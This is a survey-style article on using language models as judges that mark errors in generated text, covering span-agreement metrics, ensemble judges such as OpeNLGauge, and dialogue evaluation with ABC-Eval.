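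TIGERScore's main weakness is that it invents errors. The researchers ran it on the human-written reference answers, which should be almost free of mistakes. The larger model reported errors in 52% of the summaries, 79% of the translations and 75% of the maths solutions. Some of the errors reported in summaries may be real, and 97% of the summaries lost less than two points. The errors reported in maths solutions are harder to justify, because the answers are known and every solution that lost points lost at least two. When experts checked 50 of TIGERScore's analyses for each task, they rejected 35 of 105 explanations for summaries.

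A model can even be trained on its own annotations. In *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, Lyu, Song and Qu (2026) had a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 mark the errors in each translation 256 times, with high randomness. They kept the annotation that agreed best with the others on average, trained the model on it, and repeated the process up to three times. For comparison, they trained the same model on human annotations of the same translations.

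Models trained on their own labels found errors more accurately than models trained on human labels. Their span F1 on WMT's 2024 data was 0.497 to 0.577, depending on the training method and the number of rounds, compared with 0.454 to 0.472 after training on human labels and 0.396 without training. The method treats whatever a model marks consistently as correct. It can remove mistakes the model makes only occasionally, but it can't recover a translation error that the model misses in all 256 attempts.

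This method needs only unlabelled texts, which are plentiful for summaries and dialogue, but Lyu and colleagues tested it only on translation. It would also depend on the model using sound criteria for what counts as an error in the new kind of text.

### Several models and a supervisor

Combining different models could correct for blind spots, provided that the models don't all make the same mistakes. There is good reason to doubt this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers' families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

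k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the main dataset, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and five would be equivalent to 1.95. Adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The best single model matched or beat the majority vote on every dataset. Similarly, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the median of several judges did not do significantly better than the best judge on any of seven sets of ratings. But people often don't know beforehand which judge will be best. Both studies are about choosing an answer or rating, so they don't show whether several models together find more errors in a text than one does.

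Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *OPENLGAUGE*, built a judge for many kinds of text from several models. They used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no human labels. It works as follows:

1. Five models, from Nvidia, Alibaba, Google, Cohere and Mistral, each receive the input, the output and the definition of one aspect of quality, such as factual consistency.
2. Each model lists the errors that affect this aspect, with an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5. It then gives an overall grade in words, from "unacceptable" to "excellent". Any grade below "excellent" needs at least one error to justify it.
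3. Code converts the grades to numbers from 1 to 5 and averages them. This average is the final score.
4. A sixth model, the supervisor, merges the lists. When several models describe the same problem in roughly the same place, it keeps one mark with the highest severity. The final list has at most eight errors.

The summary in the earlier section said that pharmacies close at eight instead of six. If three models grade its consistency "poor" (2) and two grade it "fair" (3), the score is (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3)/5 = 2.4. If all five mark "eight", the merged list shows the error once. As in ESA, the score isn't calculated from the number or severity of the marks. A model can also report an omission without highlighting any words.

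The supervisor removes duplicates, but it can't check whether an error is real, because its prompt doesn't include the source text. An error that only one model marks, wrongly, therefore usually stays in the list. The only safeguard against an unreliable model is a rule that drops a model's list if the model's score differs from the average by at least one point and at least two standard deviations. With five models, this can happen only when four give the same score and the fifth differs by at least two points.

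Kartáč and colleagues then distilled the ensemble into a single model. They gathered outputs from over a hundred systems on 15 datasets covering summarization, data-to-text, dialogue, story generation and question answering, and had the ensemble annotate them for almost 40 aspects. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the roughly 38,000 resulting examples, which took six hours on one graphics card.

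### How well the scores match human ratings

The table compares OpeNLGauge with other judges on individual texts. Themis is a trained judge that gives a score and a short comment but does not mark spans. Unlike OpeNLGauge, it was trained partly on human ratings.

| Test data | Ensemble | Distilled 8B model | GPT-4 asked directly | Themis | TIGERScore | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
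| QAGS, factual consistency of summaries (Pearson) | 0.684 | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.673 | 0.499 | 0.095 |
| SummEval, four aspects of summaries (Spearman) | 0.534 | 0.502 | 0.511 | 0.553 | 0.384 | 0.258 |
| Restaurant and hotel data-to-text (Spearman) | 0.299 | 0.315 | 0.310 | 0.321 | 0.199 | 0.241 |
| Topical-Chat, dialogue (Pearson) | 0.649 | 0.540 | 0.770 | 0.733 | 0.334 | 0.269 |
| HANNA, stories (Pearson) | 0.499 | 0.482 | – | – | – | – |
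| Wiki-DA, simplification (Pearson) | 0.825 | 0.789 | – | – | – | – |

Spearman's correlation compares the order of the scores instead of their values. The figures in the data-to-text row are averages of the paper's four separate results, because its printed averages for several of the other judges don't match those results.

The ensemble judged factual consistency slightly better than Themis and clearly better than GPT-4. The distilled model matched GPT-4, while the same Llama model scored only 0.247 before training. The distilled model's training data included summaries of news from the same sources, so the test resembled what it was trained on.

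InstructScore's correlation of 0.095 isn't a fair measure of training on inserted errors, because InstructScore compares each text with a reference and wasn't trained on summaries. A summary can agree with the article while saying something quite different from the reference. InstructScore's correlation was 0.287 on the half of QAGS that uses CNN and Daily Mail stories, but −0.096 on the half that uses one-sentence summaries of BBC stories. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, which also usually rely on a reference, fell to about zero on the BBC half too. These two limitations don't explain TIGERScore's poor result, since it doesn't need a reference and was trained on summaries.

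Dialogue was harder for OpeNLGauge. The ensemble stayed well behind GPT-4 prompted directly, and the distilled model fell behind GPT-3.5 as well (0.540 against 0.592). The distilled model was not trained on one of the aspects, whether a reply uses the facts provided. Its correlation on that aspect was 0.485, well below the ensemble's 0.704 but far above TIGERScore's 0.137.

For stories, the ensemble barely improved on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. The ensemble's Spearman correlation with the human ratings was slightly higher (0.409 against 0.391), but ROUGE-1 had a higher Pearson correlation (0.524). The ensemble was worst at judging how surprising the ending was, with a correlation of 0.343. One of its five models had a correlation of almost zero on that aspect.

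Simplification, or rewriting a text in easier language, produced the best results. The distilled model was not trained on this task, yet it beat LENS, a metric designed for it, by 0.789 to 0.737. Both versions of OpeNLGauge did best at judging whether the simpler text keeps the original meaning. Simplification, like translation, should preserve most of its input's content, so this result supports transfer to similar tasks more than to open-ended writing.

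The five-model ensemble had a somewhat higher Pearson correlation than its best member on summaries from QAGS (0.684 against 0.646), dialogue (0.649 against 0.621) and simplification (0.825 against 0.776). This gain seems to conflict with Kohli's results, but averaging grades differs from taking a majority vote. If five models grade one summary 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and another 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, averaging gives 4 and 4.2, while a majority vote gives both summaries a 4.

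By Kendall's correlation, the best single model beat the ensemble on QAGS, SummEval and the stories, so part of the ensemble's advantage may come from this finer scale. The best member also varied from task to task. On SummEval, Cohere's Command R+ was the best of all the judges at factual consistency but the worst of the five models at coherence. An ensemble reduces the risk of picking a poor model for a task, even if it isn't much better than the best single model.

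### A human check of the marks

The marks can be wrong even when the correlation is good. Kartáč and colleagues had five experts check the marks and explanations for 40 basketball reports written from game data, a subject that neither OpeNLGauge nor TIGERScore was trained on.

| Judge | Marks | Correct spans | Marks without a span | Marks on correct text | Fully correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
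| Ensemble | 366 | 303 (83%) | 14 | 47 | 63% |
| Distilled model | 308 | 221 (72%) | 21 | 56 | 39% |
| TIGERScore | 65 | 21 (32%) | 42 | 2 | 38% |

The few remaining marks quoted words that weren't in the report.

TIGERScore's 32% is a misleading measure of how often it flags correct text, because in 42 of 65 cases it described an error without saying where it was. Of the 23 spans it did give, 21 were correct, a higher share than for the ensemble. Its main problem was that it located few errors, about one for every two reports, while the ensemble located more than seven per report. This may be partly because TIGERScore's training limited texts to 1,024 tokens, and tables of basketball statistics can be longer than that.

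The distilled model kept most of the ensemble's ability to locate errors but much less of its ability to explain them. Someone who uses it to correct reports should probably trust its error locations more than its explanations. The experts checked only the errors that the judges had marked, so the study doesn't show how many errors each judge missed.

### Finding errors without a list

The methods so far specify which types of error or aspects of quality the model should look for. A more open approach is to have the model identify what is wrong with a text, and to sort the answers into categories afterwards. This could help with new kinds of text, where nobody yet knows what the common errors are. It assumes that the model can recognise the important problem unaided and will group similar problems consistently.

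*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets. A model named the most important problem in each output. It then went through the problems one by one, adding each to an existing category or creating a new one, to produce a short report of error types and how often each occurred. The researchers did the same work by hand, and another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the two descriptions of each problem matched. On a sample of 50, strong models like Claude made this decision correctly 85% to 90% of the time.

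On average, GPT-4o identified the same problem as the human annotator in 66.3% of cases, and a mid-sized Qwen model did so in 68.7%. GPT-4o's rate varied widely by task: it was 94.1% for converting pizza orders into a formal representation, 65.8% for English–Russian translation, and 19.0% for answering lifestyle questions from a web forum.

Some of the mismatches were clear mistakes. One answer failed an automatic check because it gave a name in English when the expected answer was in Russian. GPT-4o blamed extra information in the answer, although adding text can't prevent a match with words already there. In another case, the person wrote that the system had hit its length limit, and the model wrote that the answer was incomplete. Both explanations were right, but the evaluation counted the difference as a failure.

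The test was easier than real use in that every output had already failed some automatic check and the model was given the correct answer. The results therefore can't show how often a model would invent problems in good text.

Grouping problems was much less reliable than finding them. Chirkova and colleagues measured grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. GPT-4o scored 0.14 against the human groupings, but 0.73 on artificial data in which it had reworded a known set of problems. People would probably disagree about the groups too, but the gap is another sign that tests on generated errors can make a method look better than it is.

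Open-ended analysis can nevertheless reveal errors that a fixed list leaves out. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a model to analyse about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and sort them into 17 categories. "Missing required element" was the second most common, after faulty logic. Three of the four taxonomies in the previous section did not count missing content as an error. However, many of the 35 datasets require specific content, which makes an omission easier to recognise than in a summary.

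Categories that come from the data also make results hard to compare over time. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which applies the method to models' reasoning, warns that a second run can produce slightly different labels and counts. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore build the list of categories once and keep it fixed for later comparisons. Another option is to mark the wrong passages first, so that changing the categories leaves the marks intact. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a model explains why each marked passage in an AI agent's work is wrong, and the categories come from these explanations.

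### Do the marks improve the score?

Kartáč and colleagues expect that listing errors first will help a model choose a better grade, just as reasoning step by step helps with other problems. Their experiments don't test this, because the models listed errors in all of them. They changed the grading scales, which made little difference to the ensemble's average results, and tried every combination of the five models. Removing the rules from the prompt lowered the ensemble's correlations by up to 5.6 percentage points, but besides justifying low grades with errors, the rules also covered sticking to one aspect and avoiding outside knowledge.

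The comparison with GPT-4 can't settle the question either, because both the model and the method differ. In translation, Fernandes and colleagues compared the two methods on one model, PaLM 2, and its scores improved when it listed errors. In grammar correction, by contrast, GPT-4's scores for whole sentences matched human judgments better than its scores for individual edits.

More accurate error reports don't necessarily give better quality scores. When Xu and colleagues retrained InstructScore on its best reports, human raters' average score for its reports rose from 0.773 to 0.879, and the share of details they judged correct rose from 77.8% to 89.4%. But its Kendall correlation with human quality scores on translation barely changed, from 0.404 to 0.403.

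Lyu and colleagues similarly found that ranking accuracy did not improve along with span detection. With the simplest of their three training methods, span F1 rose from 0.497 after one round to 0.577 after three, while accuracy in ranking individual translations fell from 0.578 to 0.530. With the other two methods, ranking accuracy hardly changed as span detection improved.

Their results for xCOMET allow an even more direct comparison, because it can either predict a score or calculate one from the error spans it marks. When given a reference translation, xCOMET ranked individual translations correctly 58.1% of the time with the predicted score and 55.3% with the span-based score. The gap was wider for whole translation systems, where the predicted score reached 0.844 on a related measure and the span-based score reached 0.757.

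All three results come from translation, where marked errors should capture quality best. They support OpeNLGauge's choice to keep the score separate from the error list. The drawback is that the list may not show why a text got its score. Each of the five models writes its own list and then grades the text, but the user sees only the merged list, which no model used when grading.

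## Whether judges and people mark the same errors in summaries and data reports

A list of errors can help someone correct a text even if it doesn't determine the score, as long as the marks are right. Most of the evidence so far on summaries and data reports comes from comparing scores, but two annotators can give a text the same score after finding different errors. To learn whether judges and people mark the same errors, researchers have to compare the marked passages.

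*LLMs as Span Annotators* does this for three kinds of text with a single set-up:

- **Data reports.** LLMs wrote short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football match reports from freshly downloaded data. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,200 of them as contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive or other.
- **Translation.** Professional translators had already marked major and minor errors in these 2,854 translations from English, following ESA.
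- **Propaganda.** Experts had marked 18 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language, in 100 news articles. Here there is no source to check the text against.

Six models received the task's guidelines and categories, the text, and the source if there was one. Each returned a list of quoted passages, with a reason and a category for each passage. For the data reports, the researchers tested 230 crowdworkers on five examples and accepted the 50 whose marks agreed best with the researchers' own. A second crowdworker annotated 475 of the reports, which shows how well two qualified people agree.

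### How the study measures agreement

The main measure is a span F1 that gives partial credit for partial overlap. The soft version ignores error categories, while the hard version gives credit only if the categories also match.

In an invented example, the data show rain on Monday and Wednesday and strong winds all week. The report reads "Expect rain on Monday and Tuesday, with light winds." A person marks "Tuesday" and "light" as contradictory. A judge marks "rain on Monday and Tuesday" as contradictory and "light" as misleading. Only 7 of the 26 characters in the judge's first mark are also in the person's marks.

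| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | (7/26 + 1)/2 = 0.63 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Hard | (7/26 + 0)/2 = 0.13 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50 | 0.21 |

Both annotators noticed the same two errors, yet the hard F1 is only 0.21.

The researchers also use gamma, which finds the best pairing between the two sets of marks and measures how much the paired marks differ in position and category. Unlike F1, it corrects for chance and gives partial credit for marks that are close but don't overlap. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and scores can be negative.

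F1 gives no credit when two annotators both leave a correct report unmarked, and gamma is undefined if either marks nothing. In these cases, the researchers use 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of errors the other annotator marked. The score is 1 if neither marked anything, and 0.25 if one marked nothing and the other marked three errors. Agreement on which texts are error-free can be poor even among people. In the web translations from *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, no pair of annotators, human or model, had an F1 above 0.18 for identifying error-free segments.

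### Results by task and model

| Model | Data reports, hard F1 | Data reports, soft F1 | Data reports, gamma | Data reports, empty-annotation score | Translation, hard F1 | Propaganda, hard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.181 | 0.377 | 0.109 | 0.418 | 0.155 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4o | 0.206 | 0.345 | 0.130 | 0.429 | 0.156 | 0.054 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.299 | 0.449 | 0.203 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.103 |
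| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.233 | 0.392 | 0.185 | 0.645 | 0.168 | 0.071 |
| o3-mini | 0.330 | 0.457 | 0.273 | 0.637 | 0.160 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.277 | 0.462 | 0.209 | 0.612 | 0.173 | 0.136 |

On data reports, o3-mini, Claude and Gemini mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two crowdworkers, which is a modest standard. When seven of the researchers annotated the same 12 reports, their average F1 with each other was 0.444 and their gamma was 0.399, both well above any model's agreement with the crowdworkers.

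Every model had a higher hard F1 on data reports than on translations, even though data reports have six error categories instead of two, which leaves more room for mismatches. This doesn't mean data reports are easier to judge, because judges score lower when people mark few errors, as in the ESA tests described earlier. The translators left 66% of the translations unmarked, while the crowdworkers left only 29% of the data reports unmarked.

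Propaganda was the hardest task. Gamma between the experts was 0.31, and the best model reached 0.20. The large gap between soft and hard F1 (0.343 against 0.136 for Gemini) shows that the models often marked the same passage as the experts but named a different technique.

The researchers compared prompts on 84 further data reports, using Llama and DeepSeek-R1. Removing the detailed guidelines made both models mark more errors and lowered F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek. Adding five demonstrations raised Llama's F1 to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek's to 0.21. The researchers therefore recommend detailed guidelines and advise against demonstrations, which they suspect are too long and complex for this task. Asking Llama to reason step by step lowered its F1 to 0.09, because its reasoning led it to leave real errors unmarked.

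### Checking the marks by hand

Low agreement doesn't show who is wrong, so the researchers checked 216 of the models' marks, half from data reports and half from propaganda, without knowing which model had made each one. They judged 49.5% fully correct. They then checked 108 of the crowdworkers' marks on data reports and judged 45% correct.

By these averages, the models were about as accurate as the crowdworkers. But the averages hide a large difference between models, which becomes clear when the counts for data reports are split into reasoning models and the rest:

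| Who made the marks | Marks checked | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 108 | 49 | 4 | 17 | 31 | 7 |
| Llama, GPT-4o, Claude | 54 | 19 | 5 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini | 54 | 33 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Only two of the 54 marks sampled from the reasoning models were incorrect, compared with more than a quarter of the crowdworkers' marks. The samples are small, with 18 marks per model, and only one researcher checked each mark. The researchers also sampled marks equally from all six categories, so rare kinds of error count as much as common ones. This means the rates aren't comparable with the 83% of spans that experts judged correct for OpeNLGauge's ensemble on basketball reports.

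Of the characters that the models marked correctly, people had marked about 24% as the same kind of error and 27% as a different kind, and had left 49% unmarked. A judge that produced only these correct marks would therefore have a hard precision of about 0.24. The six models' actual precision on data reports ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. A judge's F1 against a single crowdworker is thus weak evidence of its accuracy, whether the score is low or matches the agreement between two crowdworkers.

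A more direct test is to have other people settle the disagreements. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators who reviewed conflicts over hallucinations mostly sided with the LLMs. But they could see the LLMs' reasons and marked passages, and the researchers found that this can influence the decision. A fairer test would also give the adjudicators a written reason for the human decision, or hide both sides' reasons.

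### Hotel summaries

The human marks in *Real-World Summarization* are even less reliable. The paper studies one-sentence highlights that the travel site trivago generates from hotel descriptions with an LLM. Two crowdworkers checked each of 496 highlights and marked any errors as incorrect, misleading or not checkable.

| Comparison with the first set of human marks | Longer descriptions, hard F1 | Longer descriptions, soft F1 | Shorter descriptions, hard F1 | Shorter descriptions, soft F1 |
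|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second set of human marks | 0.199 | 0.340 | 0.106 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | 0.092 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.270 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.069 | 0.157 | 0.074 | 0.197 |

The researchers' conclusion that no LLM reached the human baseline holds only for longer descriptions. On shorter ones, GPT-4o had a higher hard F1 than the second set of crowdworkers, and it was about level with the first set when scored against the second set's marks (0.104 against 0.106).

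We can't infer much about accuracy from either result. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed both attention checks, one of which described a Dubai hotel as having views across the Hudson River. Experts reviewed 60 of the human marks and found no error in 32 of them. False marks were more common with longer descriptions, probably because crowdworkers marked facts as errors when they couldn't quickly find them in the text.

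GPT-4o marked far too much and often gave nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very little but was usually right. They would need opposite corrections, so a trial on one model is a poor guide to prompting another.

### Results with newer models

Both of these studies use models from early 2025 or before. Three studies from 2026 use newer models, but none includes the strongest models of late 2026.

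*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six existing sets of human-marked hallucinations. Huang and Lane prompted GPT-5-mini to mark unsupported passages and measured F1 over individual words. The model scored 0.528 on data reports, 0.495 on summaries and 0.435 on translations, so there is no sign that it is worse at locating hallucinations outside translation.

However, the F1 depends on how common the errors are. More than half of the summaries come from a set in which about 47% of the words are hallucinated, and a judge that marked every word there as an error would get an F1 of about 0.64. In another set, where 3% are hallucinated, the same judge would get about 0.06.

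Models trained on hallucinations marked by people did well on texts similar to their training data and much worse on others. One such model scored 0.654 on data reports, beating GPT-5-mini, but only 0.354 on biographies, where GPT-5-mini scored 0.525. xCOMET showed a similar drop when researchers moved it from translations to summaries.

All the data reports in this benchmark come from RAGTruth, a collection of LLM outputs with human-marked hallucinations. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original RAGTruth labels with a refined version. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of those the original annotators had marked no hallucination. In one example, the source reports that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and five crew, but the output gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". If the refined labels are right, a judge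 that caught such errors would lose points under the original ones.

#### Dialogue summaries

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges on 192 summaries of conversations between people and AI assistants. Two trained annotators checked each summary for ten types of error and recorded the sentences involved, and the researchers resolved disagreements. The judges checked each sentence for one type of error at a time. For missed turns (parts of the conversation that the summary ignores), they checked each turn of the dialogue instead, so that each omission had a definite location.

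Balanced accuracy, the measure in the table, averages the share of faulty sentences that a judge flags and the share of sound sentences that it does not flag. A judge that flags 6 of 10 faulty sentences and 18 of 90 sound ones scores (60 + 80)/2 = 70, compared with 50 for random guessing.

| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Presents a speaker's claim as fact | 86.7 | 76.1 |
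| Ignores a whole turn | 81.9 | 58.5 |
| Adds an outside explanation | 72.7 | 78.1 |
| Attributes words to the wrong speaker | 69.9 | 69.2 |
| Connects details that don't belong together | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| Adds something nobody said | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Puts turns in the wrong order | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| Changes the meaning of a word or phrase | 58.7 | 53.6 |

The annotators labelled whole sentences, so disagreement over where an error begins and ends can't explain the low figures. The category with the lowest figure is the one most like a mistranslation. It covers exaggerations, misread idioms and changes such as turning a request for a steak and mushroom recipe into one for steak and tofu. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate more changes in meaning than the annotators, who applied a fairly strict standard.

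The judges were also only modestly accurate when they looked for hallucinations of any type. Listing the specific types in the prompt raised GPT-5's balanced accuracy only from 58.6 to 60.6, and Claude's from 58.4 to 62.5.

#### Data reports on five subjects

For *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, three researchers marked errors in 240 reports by four systems. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.37 for labels on individual words to 0.58 for the number of errors per report and 0.90 for each system's average.

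The researchers compared GPT-5.1 with people only on system averages, where the correlation ranged from 0.73 for ice hockey to 0.94 for weather and phones. Each correlation is based on four systems that differed widely in quality, so a judge could rank them well while marking many of the wrong words.

The researchers write that they couldn't compare GPT-5.1's spans with human ones because there is no direct way to merge three people's marks. But they could have compared the model with each person separately and averaged the results, as in *Beyond Prompts*.

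They compared GPT-5.1's marks with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, word by word, on reports from 14 systems. The correlation was 0.58 for individual words and 0.96 for system averages. The two strong models gave similar results, but they may share mistakes, as Kohli found for judges in another task.

### Why the marks differ

Disagreement over spans has at least three causes: unclear guidelines, several defensible ways to mark the same error, and misreading of the source. Each needs a different remedy, but an F1 score does not distinguish between them.

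#### Unclear guidelines

Some categories leave too much to the annotator's judgment. In the 240 data reports, the three researchers barely agreed on which words were "misleading" (an alpha of 0.02), compared with an alpha of 0.37 for "incorrect fact". The models also differed in how they used categories. In the weather reports, GPT-5.1 marked seven passages as misleading and 20 as not checkable, while Gemini marked 57 as misleading and one as not checkable.

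More precise instructions should help, but models don't always follow them. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, models had instructions to accept rounded figures in weather forecasts and to ignore subjective statements. Some still marked rounded values as misleading and phrases like "long-lasting usage" as factual errors.

#### Several defensible markings

Annotators who agree on an error may still highlight different words. If a phone report gives the wrong battery, one person might mark "5000 mAh" and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". *Enoki* (2026) gives an example from a news summary in which the only unsupported word is "Waze", but the annotator marked the whole sentence. A judge that marks only "Waze" gets no credit under exact matching, even though it locates the error better than the annotator did.

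A convention for how much text to mark can reduce this problem, but studies choose different ones. *LLMs as Span Annotators* tells annotators to mark the longest continuous passage, meaning the whole fact instead of a single word. The annotators of the 240 data reports had to mark the shortest passage that represents the error. A judge that follows one convention will score badly on labels made under the other.

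*Enoki* instead uses a more tolerant scoring rule, which counts a judge's mark as correct if it lies entirely within a human mark. This solves the Waze problem but favours very short marks, since a judge could get full credit for marking one word of a wrong sentence without having identified the wrong part. The any-overlap rule used for translation favours long marks.

#### Misreading the source

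Some marks are wrong under any guidelines. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, models sometimes reported that there were no wind measurements when the data contained them. People make similar mistakes, and crowdworkers overlooked facts in long hotel descriptions. Fixing such mistakes takes more careful reading, not a better category list or a more tolerant matching rule, so this is where newer models should help most. Two of the reasoning models' 54 marks were incorrect, which suggests that they already seldom misread the data, and that many of their remaining disagreements with people concerned categories, boundaries or errors that the people had missed.

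### How a model points to a passage

A judge can also identify an error correctly but fail to indicate where it is. LLMs produce text, and software has to connect their answer to the right place in the report. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared three ways of doing this:

- **Tagging:** the model copies the whole text and puts tags around each error.
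- **Indexing:** the model gives the positions of the first and last characters.
- **Matching:** the model quotes the faulty words, and software searches for them in the text. GEMBA-MQM and *LLMs as Span Annotators* both use this method.

On 867 translations that contained errors, GPT-5-mini had almost the same hard F1 with tagging (0.122) and matching (0.121). It scored only 0.080 with indexing, because models are bad at counting characters. Adding position numbers to the text raised the indexing score to 0.113.

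Tagging requires the model to write the most text. The average translation had 250 characters and 2.2 errors of about 14 characters each. For a translation like that, the paper's formulas give an output of about 312 characters for tagging, 107 for matching and 37 for indexing. The difference is larger for longer texts with few errors.

Matching fails if the quotation isn't exact. Models tend to correct what they copy, so a judge might fix the spelling mistake it is meant to report. Semin and colleagues prevent this by controlling which words the model can produce. A quotation must start with a word or word fragment from the text, and the model must then either continue with what comes next in the text or close the quotation. This guarantees a match but requires access to the model's word probabilities, so it didn't work with GPT-5-mini. The method made little difference to the scores on translation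 errors.

Quotations can also be ambiguous. If a basketball report contains the number 15 three times and only the second is wrong, quoting "15" doesn't identify the error. Semin and colleagues had the model add which occurrence it was quoting. This usually raised F1 by about 30 to 50 percentage points in an artificial task with many repeated phrases, but it didn't clearly help with translation errors, where most of the marked passages appeared only once.

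### Repeated runs

Semin and colleagues also ran each open model five times with different random seeds. On translation errors, the hard F1 typically had a standard deviation of 0.51 percentage points across runs. The overall scores were therefore stable, although half a point is a noticeable fraction of scores this low.

This doesn't show that the models marked the same passages each time. If a report contains six errors, a judge could find three in one run and the other three in the next, with the same F1 both times. That difference can be ignored when comparing systems, but a person correcting the report would get a different list of errors from each run.

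## Dialogue and stories, where many different outputs are good

A judge can check a summary or a data report against its source. A chatbot's reply often has no such source, and one message can have many good replies that share hardly a word. In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that he can't climb stairs because of a bad knee. A few messages later he writes, "I have a free day in Paris. What should I do?" Three chatbots answer:

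- **Reply A:** "Paris has many interesting sights. I hope you enjoy your day there."
- **Reply B:** "Take a boat along the Seine at dusk, when the lights come on. Start at the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1899 and was meant to stand for only 20 years."
- **Reply C:** "Climb up to the dome of Sacré-Cœur. You can see the whole city from there."

The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, so Reply B contains a minor error. Reply C doesn't account for the knee, which is a major error. The table uses the MQM weights for both errors and also shows the ratings a typical user might give.

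| Reply | Error score, judge sees the whole conversation | Error score, judge sees only the last message | Holistic rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| C | −5 | 0 | 1 |

Error marking ranks the useless reply first. The holistic rating ranks the replies sensibly, but the developer can't tell from Reply C's score of 1 that the chatbot forgot what the user had said.

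The advice in Reply C is bad only because of what the user said earlier about his knee, so the judge needs the whole conversation. An annotator could reasonably highlight "Climb", the full sentence or the user's remark. Other faults have no specific location. For example, a chatbot may change the subject every few messages without ever writing a reply that is faulty by itself.

Reply A has a different problem because it contains no specific error for annotators to mark. A taxonomy can list "unhelpful" or "dull" as an error, but annotators then have to agree on how helpful or interesting a reply should be.

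### ABC-Eval

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) labelled whole messages, so annotators didn't have to decide where in a message to put a mark. For its method, ABC-Eval, 46 students held 400 conversations of about 30 messages each with four chatbots, and rated each conversation afterwards. Paid annotators then read the conversations and checked every chatbot message for each of 16 behaviours.

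Ten of the behaviours are faults, such as contradicting the user, ignoring what the user just said or violating common sense. The other six are neutral or good, such as showing empathy, using a fact correctly or following up on the user's last message. A conversation's result is the share of chatbot messages that show each behaviour, with no severity ratings or total score.

How much annotators agreed depended heavily on how the researchers organised the work. In the first pilot, annotators handled all the labels at once and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.18. The researchers then split the labels into tasks of one to four labels each. Among graduate students, who took part in both pilots, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. For the main study, annotators also had to pass a training course of three practice conversations per task. Two people annotated 100 of the conversations, and they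 agreed more on most behaviour labels than on ratings of qualities such as consistency or relevance.

The labels also distinguished the chatbots better than some of the corresponding ratings did. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the rate of self-contradiction differed significantly in five of the six pairs. Consistency ratings differed significantly in at most two pairs, whether annotators rated single messages or whole conversations.

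Finch and colleagues then tested how well the labels predicted the quality ratings given by the students who had held the conversations. Empathy, relevance, consistency and common sense mattered most, while the chatbots' use of factual knowledge mattered little. Together, the labels predicted the students' ratings better than the annotators' ratings of separate qualities did.

Even so, judging by the scales of the published charts, all 16 labels together accounted for less than a third of the variation in the students' ratings, and no single label accounted for much more than a tenth. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since a student's rating of a conversation depends on mood and taste as well as on the chatbot. Some may come from qualities that none of the labels cover, such as humour.

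The empathy results bear directly on Reply A. "Empathetic" and "lack of empathy" each helped to predict quality when the other was already in the model. Users therefore distinguish a chatbot that never misreads their feelings from one that responds to them warmly. An evaluation that marked only errors would have missed the effect of warmth.

An annotator took about 15 minutes per conversation to apply the final set of detailed labels, compared with less than three minutes to rate the whole conversation on eight qualities.

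### An early LLM judge on the same labels

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on nine of the ABC-Eval labels, using 1,634 chatbot messages from 108 conversations that two people had annotated. The F1 in the table covers only the messages that show the behaviour, and the human figure compares one annotator with the other.

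| Behaviour | F1, second human | F1, GPT-3.5 | Messages flagged by humans | Messages flagged by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 69.7 | 19.3 | 618 | 146 |
| Wrong fact | 67.8 | 41.0 | 122 | 146 |
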